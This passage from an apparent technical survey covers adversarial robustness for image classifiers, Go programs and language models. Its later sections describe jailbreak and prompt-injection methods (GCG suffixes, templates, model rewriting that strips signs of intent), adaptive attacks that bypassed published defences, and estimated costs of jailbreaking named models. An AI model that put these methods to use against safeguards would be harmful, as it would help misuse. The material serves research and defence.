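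Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective, the lead of a wrong class over the right one. The lead is above zero exactly when the network makes a mistake. Their attack, called BETA for "best targeted attack", works as follows:

1. For each wrong class, start a separate change to the image.
2. Take gradient steps that raise that class's score relative to the right class's score, and pull the result back inside the budget after each step.
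3. Compare the finished changes and keep the one with the largest lead.

The defender then trains on that image with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the two players now optimise different quantities.

Attacks based on a wrong class's lead over the correct one are much older than BETA, going back to Carlini and Wagner, and one of the attacks in AutoAttack also targets each wrong class in turn. So BETA performs much like existing attacks. On nine strong RobustBench networks, 30 steps of BETA left accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack's own targeted attack, also cut to 30 steps, matched BETA or did slightly better on all nine.

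The larger difference appeared in training. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it with five attacks at the standard budget. The table gives the lowest of the five results:

| Training method | Clean | Robust, best network | Robust, last network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
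| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

(Clean accuracy is for the best network, chosen by early stopping.)

Training with BETA almost eliminated robust overfitting, the loss of test robustness late in training. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective. That may be right for this network, but training on large amounts of generated data also greatly reduces robust overfitting without changing the objective, so the objective is probably not the only cause.

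With early stopping, BETA was only 0.7 points ahead of PGD at the same number of steps. BETA needs nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 instead of one, so ten-step BETA takes about eight times as much computation as ten-step PGD, and far more on a dataset with 1,000 classes. Early stopping provides most of the benefit with less computation.

The theoretical guarantee also depends on finding the largest possible lead, which the experiments can't ensure. Robey and colleagues prove that no adversarial example exists if that lead is zero or below, but gradient steps on a deep network may miss it, just as PGD may miss the highest loss. For the simpler case of two-layer networks, Mianjy and Arora's *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* proves that both the attack and the training converge at any width when the attacker maximises a lower bound on the error. The proof assumes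 that a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, which is generally not true of photographs.

### Equilibria with low robust accuracy

A proof that training reaches an equilibrium would give little information about how robust the network is. On the striped line from the TRADES example, the attacker can move every point of the first class right by ε/2, half the width of a stripe, and every point of the second class left by the same distance. Points from neighbouring stripes then land in the same places, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer reaches that limit, and no attack can lower its score. Neither player can improve, so the game is in equilibrium.

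The very small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD ended up similarly, giving every image the same answer and reaching about 10% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues say that solving the min-max problem isn't enough, because the loss at the solution also has to be small. For a given set of permitted changes, they attribute that loss to the network's design, and in their experiments it fell as the networks grew.

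Further progress in the game can reduce robustness on new images. Rice and colleagues found this effect, called robust overfitting, in a network that kept getting closer to solving the game on its training photographs while becoming less robust on photographs it hadn't seen.

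## Attacks outside the set trained against: other perturbations and Go programs

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the changes that its training attack searches over. Training against ℓ∞ attacks uses many images in which every colour value has changed by up to 8/255, but none with a few bright specks or fog added. Go programs have a similar problem because, although the rules fix which moves are legal, there are far too many strategies to train against them all.

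### From one norm to another

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained the same small CIFAR-10 network against different kinds of attack. Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2, they used the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ1 budget of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white. The ℓ∞ budget permits a total change eight times as large, but only if the attacker spreads it over the whole image. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all three attacks:

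| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ1 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| The worst of all three | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 or ℓ∞, one per batch | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks gives fair protection against small ℓ2 changes and almost none against ℓ1 changes. Progress on the ℓ∞ leaderboard has hardly improved protection against ℓ1 changes. Gowal and colleagues' large 2020 network kept 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks on 1,000 test images, 17 points more than the small network, but only 8.1% under ℓ1 attacks.

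### Training on several norms at once

The most direct remedy is to run all three attacks on every training image and train on whichever does the most damage. Compared with ℓ∞ training, this raised union accuracy from 6.3% to 44.0%. It lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points and ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.4 points, and each pass through the data took about three times as long.

Croce and Hein's own method avoids most of the extra computation by leaving out the ℓ2 attack and running either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch. A linear classifier that withstands two changes also withstands any weighted average of them, because the average's effect on the score lies between theirs. Every ℓ2 change up to a length of about 0.6 is an average of permitted ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes, so the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 needs no separate training. Deep networks aren't linear, so this guarantee doesn't extend to them, but the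 network trained this way still kept 66.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, close to the 68.7% from training on them directly.

As the geometry predicts, the shortcut stops working outside the region it covers. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) raised the ℓ2 budget to 1.5, well outside that region. The shortcut then gave 25.5% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, while training on the worst of all three attacks gave 35.7% but lowered clean accuracy by nine points.

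Developers can also train a finished network against attacks in the other norms. Three more passes through the data with the shortcut raised the union accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' network from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy by 11 points. Jiang and Singh reached 53.3% with the same network by also training it to give similar outputs on the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbed versions of an image. Later gains have been modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods.

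### Fog, snow and warped images

Many changes don't fit any of these norms. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, designed several attacks of this kind. The fog attack, for example, takes a program that draws realistic fog and adjusts its settings until the network makes a mistake. The elastic attack shifts parts of the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber. Croce and Hein ran these and a few others against larger CIFAR-10 networks that had never trained on them:

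| Attack | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training | ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| Snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| Gabor noise (a striped texture) | 35.0% | 52.5% | 50.2% |
| Elastic warping | 0.2% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
| A few pixels, changed freely | 0.1% | 7.3% | 39.5% |
| A patch | 8.1% | 21.6% | 37.7% |
| A frame around the image | 2.6% | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Changes to JPEG coefficients | 0.0% | 5.1% | 38.7% |
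| All eight | 0.0% | 2.0% | 15.9% |

ℓ∞ training carries over surprisingly well to warped images, but it makes the network worse in fog. Adding ℓ1 attacks helps a lot when the attacker changes a few pixels, a patch or the JPEG coefficients, and doesn't help against fog, snow, Gabor noise or warping. Training on more norms therefore seems to cover more of the attacks that resemble those norms, which is less than general robustness.

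Training against a stronger ℓ∞ attack can even make a network less robust to other kinds of attack. On 100 ImageNet classes, Kang and colleagues scored each network by its accuracy under an attack, as a percentage of the accuracy achieved by training against that same attack. When they raised the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average over six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Testing only against ℓ∞ attacks would have missed this drop. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks averaged up to 50.7 on the unforeseen attacks, and combining ℓ2 with ℓ∞ attacks doubled the computation but raised the average only to 50.9.

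*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that networks are vulnerable to small rotations and shifts, and that gradient-based attacks can't reliably find the worst ones, so developers can't protect against rotation just by swapping it into PGD training. Current networks do very badly when an attacker can choose freely among many kinds of change. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

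### KataGo and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so it rarely met an opponent that played very differently from itself.

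In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network to predict its replies, but couldn't see the weights or gradients. After training with about a tenth as much computation as KataGo, it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. But amateurs beat the program easily, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out.

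The cyclic attack wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses the whole ring. A human can avoid this by capturing the small group inside first. The same attack worked on several other superhuman Go programs.

### Three defences

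Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defended program, usually starting from an existing attacker. The costs below include the cost of that earlier attacker, and are percentages of the defender's entire training cost:

| Defender | New attacker | Attacker's wins | Defender's visits | Attacker's cost |
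|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 56% | 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% | 512 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |

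**Hand-made positions.** In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it against the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions typical of that attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker stopped winning, but retrained versions of it still won. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, the gift attack, which leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. A rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. After the developer added examples of the new attacks to the training, the gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. Another cyclic attacker then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even though it searched 65,536 positions per move, a thousand times more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

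**Repeated rounds.** Tseng and colleagues next automated the contest, starting from the original attacker and the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, they did the following:

1. Train the defender, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until it stops improving against that attacker.
2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker against it, until the attacker wins most games at a chosen number of visits or the computing budget runs out.

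With moderate search, each defender learned to beat the attacker it had trained against. But the ninth attacker still won 59% of games against the ninth defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. To check that the defender hadn't just learned to handle one family of attackers, Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker from an early version of the original, without using any of the intermediate defenders. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence helped when the defender could search more.

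KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points first. Its developer suspected that it had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can use the whole board at every layer. The program reached about the level of the best human players, but the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it without retraining and 78% after retraining. The 467% in the table mostly reflects how little training the transformer had. Adapting the attacker took 409 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), while training the transformer took 563.

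### Did the rounds converge?

Over the nine rounds, each defender could still beat the earlier attackers, probably because games from all the previous rounds stayed in its training data. The contest therefore didn't cycle as matching pennies does. There is some evidence that later attacks took more compute. The first-round attacker needed 238 GPU-days to work up to a defender with 1,024 visits, while the ninth needed 1,005 to reach one with 512. Attacks also became weaker, with the win rate at 4,096 visits falling from 97% for the original attacker to 59% for the ninth.

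But the trend was far from smooth. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their own defenders at 16 visits or more, so someone who stopped after round eight might have thought the defence had succeeded. The ninth attacker then beat the ninth defender and all the earlier ones, which is why Tseng and colleagues think the failed attackers had got stuck during training. A failed attack was therefore weak evidence of robustness, as it is with image classifiers.

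KataGo's main training run shows no sign of convergence. These are the cyclic attackers trained against three successive networks, with costs that leave out the earlier attacker each one started from:

| KataGo network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Added training cost |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 1,155 GPU-days |
| December 2023 | 65% | 1,098 GPU-days |
| May 2024 | 75% | 293 GPU-days |

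The table shows that a year of adding positions to KataGo's training hadn't made new attacks harder to find. KataGo didn't necessarily become easier to beat, since part of the fall in compute may come from better training settings for the last attacker. The automated rounds used a far higher share of games against attackers, which may be why they had more effect.

All nine attackers from the automated rounds used a ring and differed mainly in the size and shape of the group inside it. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks can stop them all, but the defenders had to learn each variation almost from scratch. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training narrowed the range of attacks that work, since one later attacker built nearly the same inner shape every time. Nobody has measured how many other shapes would work.

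The process is slow because the defender needs a supply of new attacks to learn from, and training attackers takes far more compute than fixing a known attack. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. PGD can produce a new attack on an image in ten steps, so an image classifier can face a new one at every update, whereas the Go defender faced only nine attackers in total. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to train varied attackers with less compute, or letting the defender keep learning while someone attacks it.

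The contest could in principle end, because Go is a finite game and perfect play exists. It may nearly have ended on small boards. KataGo's developer considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, and none of the new attackers won with a ring or a gift on boards smaller than 11 by 11. The best evidence for the full board is now more than two years old. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack the larger networks that KataGo's developer began releasing in May 2024, and the program was still receiving updates in August 2026.

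## Attack and defence costs in language models

Someone attacking a language model can write almost anything, whereas an opponent in Go is limited to legal moves. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get help with something the developer has trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else.

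A size limit works fairly well for images because a change of 8/255 rarely alters what a picture shows. In text, adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning, while translating a whole request into another language can leave it intact. Researchers therefore have no agreed set of permitted changes for text, and adversarial training needs such a set to search. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, an OpenAI study, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out that a safety policy can be used to judge whether a given rewrite still asks for something forbidden, but nobody can efficiently explore all the possible rewrites in advance.

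Researchers can still set an arbitrary limit, such as ten extra tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that allows about 10⁴⁷ different endings to the same text. The effort needed to find an ending that works is more informative than whether one exists. Computer security measures this effort by the work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break in. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue for applying this measure to language models.

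### Adversarial training on text

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute attacks and defences need in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They mostly studied classifiers, because a program can check a classifier's answer, whereas someone has to judge whether a written answer is harmful. Their main models, from the Pythia family, had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The tasks included recognising spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones and picking the less harmful of two conversations. Even the smallest model classified at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly.

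Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the text. Tokens come in whole units, so GCG can't take small steps along the gradient as PGD does. Instead, it uses the gradient to pick out promising token swaps, tries 128 of them on the model, keeps the best and repeats. The added text usually looks like gibberish.

Howe and colleagues report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong after the attack. Robust accuracy is then clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

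Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds:

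1. Attack some of the training examples, using the current model, and add 200 attacked examples to a pool.
2. Put together 1,000 training examples, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest clean. Once the pool holds more than 800, favour recent examples and those with a high loss.
3. Train the model on these examples and save a copy.
4. Make the attack stronger and start the next round.

The training attack used about 8 GCG steps per example at the start and 64 by the last round. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, even when the test attack used 128 steps. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% for models of every size. Five rounds produce 1,000 attacked examples, far fewer than adversarial training of image classifiers typically uses.

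Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers nearly always lose some. One likely reason is that this threat model is narrow. A model can learn to ignore gibberish at the end of an email without losing any of the features it uses to recognise spam.

### Attack compute against defence compute

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation, since each round costs more. To see which side gains as both spend more, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation spent on adversarial training along the horizontal axis and the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate along the vertical one. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

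attack compute = constant × (defence compute)^s

With a slope of 1, the attack success rate stays at 2% if both sides double their spending. The slope was below 1 at every model size studied, so the attacker can maintain that rate while increasing spending by a smaller factor than the defender.

Suppose the slope is 0.5, a value chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. A developer has used 10¹⁷ operations for adversarial training, and an attacker needs 10¹⁴ operations per input. If the developer uses 100 times as much compute, the attacker needs 100^0.5 = 10 times as much, or 10¹⁵ operations per input. Attackers whose compute also grew a hundredfold, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per input, would have ten times as much as they need.

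The developer can also switch to a larger model. In the spam experiments, the lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so the attacker needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. If a larger model's line were five times higher (again an assumed figure), the attacker would need 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. Training the smaller model for longer to get the same increase would take 25 times as much defence compute, because 25^0.5 = 5. Howe and colleagues conclude that, if the shift continues, sufficiently large models could take more computation to attack than to defend.

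That forecast is much less certain than the slopes. The plot leaves out the compute needed to pretrain a larger model and to run it each time someone uses it. It also compares the compute a developer uses once with the compute an attacker uses on a single input. The developer's training, once finished, protects against every attacker. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who can switch to another input after each failure needs about 50 attempts on average. Such trends can also stop holding within a year, as the 2023 scaling law for CIFAR-10 did.

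Finding training attacks with less compute could also shift the balance between attack and defence. Howe and colleagues mention methods that alter a model's internal values directly instead of searching for tokens. With these methods, increasing the compute used for defence might raise the compute needed for a successful attack by more than it does now.

### Attacks that the training didn't cover

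Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a 25-token ending one token at a time without gradients. Training on random endings, a weak attack, helped much less against GCG. The smallest models still failed on up to three quarters of the inputs attacked with GCG, down from more than 95%, and larger models benefited even less.

Moving the added tokens had a bigger effect. When the attacker put them 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put them at the beginning, training against tokens at the end did not reliably protect any model. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once per model because it takes far more computation. A person would see these as the same trick, much as the nine Go attackers all built variations on a ring.

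An attacker who knows how a model was trained can easily think of a new place to put the attack's tokens, and this may matter more than the slope. When Howe and colleagues redrew the plot for attacks that the training hadn't covered, the slopes were worse for the defender.

### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested attacks on models that write answers, using 200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. They gave the attacker up to ten attempts at each request and had another language model judge every answer. A risk-compute curve shows how the share of requests for which the attack has succeeded changes with the average computation spent. Once the attack has worked on a request, no further computation is counted for it.

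Suppose there are four requests and each attempt costs 5 units. The attack succeeds on the first request at the first attempt, on the second at the third attempt, and never on the other two. After one attempt at each, the risk is 25% and the average cost is 5. With up to three attempts at each, the risk reaches 50% at an average cost of 5 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 12.5. The curve runs through both points.

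They compared GCG with two attacks that write ordinary language. In one, a language model rewrites the request after each failure. The other wraps the request in ready-made templates. These are the costs of reaching 50% risk for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, in trillions of operations:

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Success within ten attempts, smallest and largest |
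|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99%, 73% |
| Rewriting by a model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99%, 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99%, 94% |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can choose templates, so the extra compute GCG needs gives little protection.

Part of the contrast comes from how the study counts compute. GCG runs the target model on 128 candidates at every step, so its compute rises almost in proportion to the target's size, and the largest model is about 14 times the size of the smallest. A template attack runs the target once. Under the published formula, the judge accounts for nearly all the compute in a template attack on the smallest model, because it has 8 billion parameters regardless of the target. A real attacker could read the answers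 and skip the judge. The success rates are better evidence about the effect of size, and they suggest that larger models are somewhat more resistant to a short GCG attack but hardly more resistant to templates.

The compute involved is also small in absolute terms. A full GCG run over the 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or at most three minutes per request.

Attackers can avoid some of the computation a large model requires by preparing the attack on a small one. GCG endings computed on the 0.5-billion-parameter model worked on 15% of requests to a different model with 8 billion parameters. More steps did not help after that, so the attack never reached 50% risk.

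Further training by the developer didn't always increase the computation an attacker needed. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model with a public version from each stage of its training. The template attack needed 9.2 trillion operations to reach 50% risk before the model had learned to follow instructions, and 52.4 trillion after training on example answers. The figure fell to 40.9 trillion after training on people's preferences between answers, and to 25.7 trillion after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A developer who tested the model after training on example answers, but released it after reinforcement learning, would have overestimated the computation an attacker needed by a factor of two.

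Dedicated safety training can leave gaps as well. A version of Qwen3 with extra safety training took somewhat more compute to attack with ordinary language. But GCG reached 50% risk on this safer version after 189 trillion operations, and never reached it on the original model. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used attacks in natural language, which look nothing like the endings GCG adds to prompts. The compute needed for a template attack on the safer version also varied about fivefold with the kind of harm, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime.

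None of these attacks adapts to a particular defence, so the true costs are probably lower. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences and bypassed them all, usually with a success rate above 90%. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

### How developers retrain, and longer reasoning as a defence

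The developers of the leading models run a looser version of the same loop, training their models against known attacks while attackers discover new ones. Zaremba and colleagues compare this to "whack-a-mole". The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes companies putting more effort into finding universal jailbreaks (methods that work on many different harmful requests) and fixing them quickly. Some companies have also added separate models that monitor conversations as they happen, so an attacker has to get past a second system.

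Zaremba and colleagues looked for a defence that doesn't depend on knowing the attack. They varied how long OpenAI's o1 models reasoned in writing before answering, and did not train the models against the attacks in the study. In one set of tests, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer.

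More reasoning by the model usually lowered the attacker's success rate, often to nearly zero. This held for attacks that filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, for an automated attacker that learned from up to 25 failed attempts, and for instructions planted in web pages. The strongest attack replaced the passage with numbers optimised by gradient descent, which an ordinary user couldn't do. Reasoning helped against that too, but with enough freedom the attack still succeeded almost every time.

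The results were much weaker when the rule was unclear. For requests about misuse, the automated attacker usually removed the sign of bad intent and asked for general information on the same subject. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policy, since the policy may allow the more innocent request. As in the invalid-image problem, it is no longer clear that the model's answer is wrong.

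Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks. Doubling the attacker's work is useful, but the developer pays for the longer reasoning on every request, including harmless ones.

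Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, later confirmed that longer reasoning makes smaller open models more robust, but found that it made models less robust when the attacker could see the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues also found an attack that gets a model to reason less, though a developer can watch for answers with unusually little reasoning.

Images were another weak point. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, whose team includes Bartoldson and Fort, note that longer reasoning reduced the success rate of one set of attacked images against an o1 model only from 46% to 39%. They suspected that a model can't reason its way to the right answer if the attack has already spoiled its view of the picture. To test this, they compared three versions of LLaVA, a small model that accepts images, with different amounts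 of adversarial training:

| Adversarial training | Accuracy on attacked images | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Only the two adversarially trained versions had statistically significant gains. With 200 images, though, the difference between gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points is slight. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points.

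McDonald and colleagues got a clearer result from a test with PGD, in which they told each model to trust a written description over the image and repeated the description five times. This raised the average number of PGD steps needed to force a chosen wrong answer from 25 to 63 for the model with heavy adversarial training, and from 6 to 7 for the model without it. The test is artificial because the description contained the right answer, but that makes the second model's failure more striking. At least for images, extra computation at the time of use seems to add to adversarial training rather than replace it.

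### What it costs to break current safeguards

The best public figures on how hard the most widely used systems are to attack come from testers who try to break them. The UK government's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while breaking the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

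Two models are too few to show a trend, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives the time needed to jailbreak a model as 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also estimates that models with public weights are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals or switch off the monitoring, and the developer can't fix copies that other people already have.

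The institute found almost no connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort developers put into building and testing defences. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that increasing a model's size does little to improve robustness without adversarial training.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives July 2026 estimates of how much money an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300.

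One group could not find a jailbreak for less than $14,000, but a better attacker might. The price per misuse could also be far lower than the price of the search, because an attacker can reuse or share a universal jailbreak until the developer notices and blocks it, whereas an adversarial image usually has to be computed again for each photograph. An attacker who doesn't care which model provides the information can start with the ones that cost less than $300 to jailbreak.
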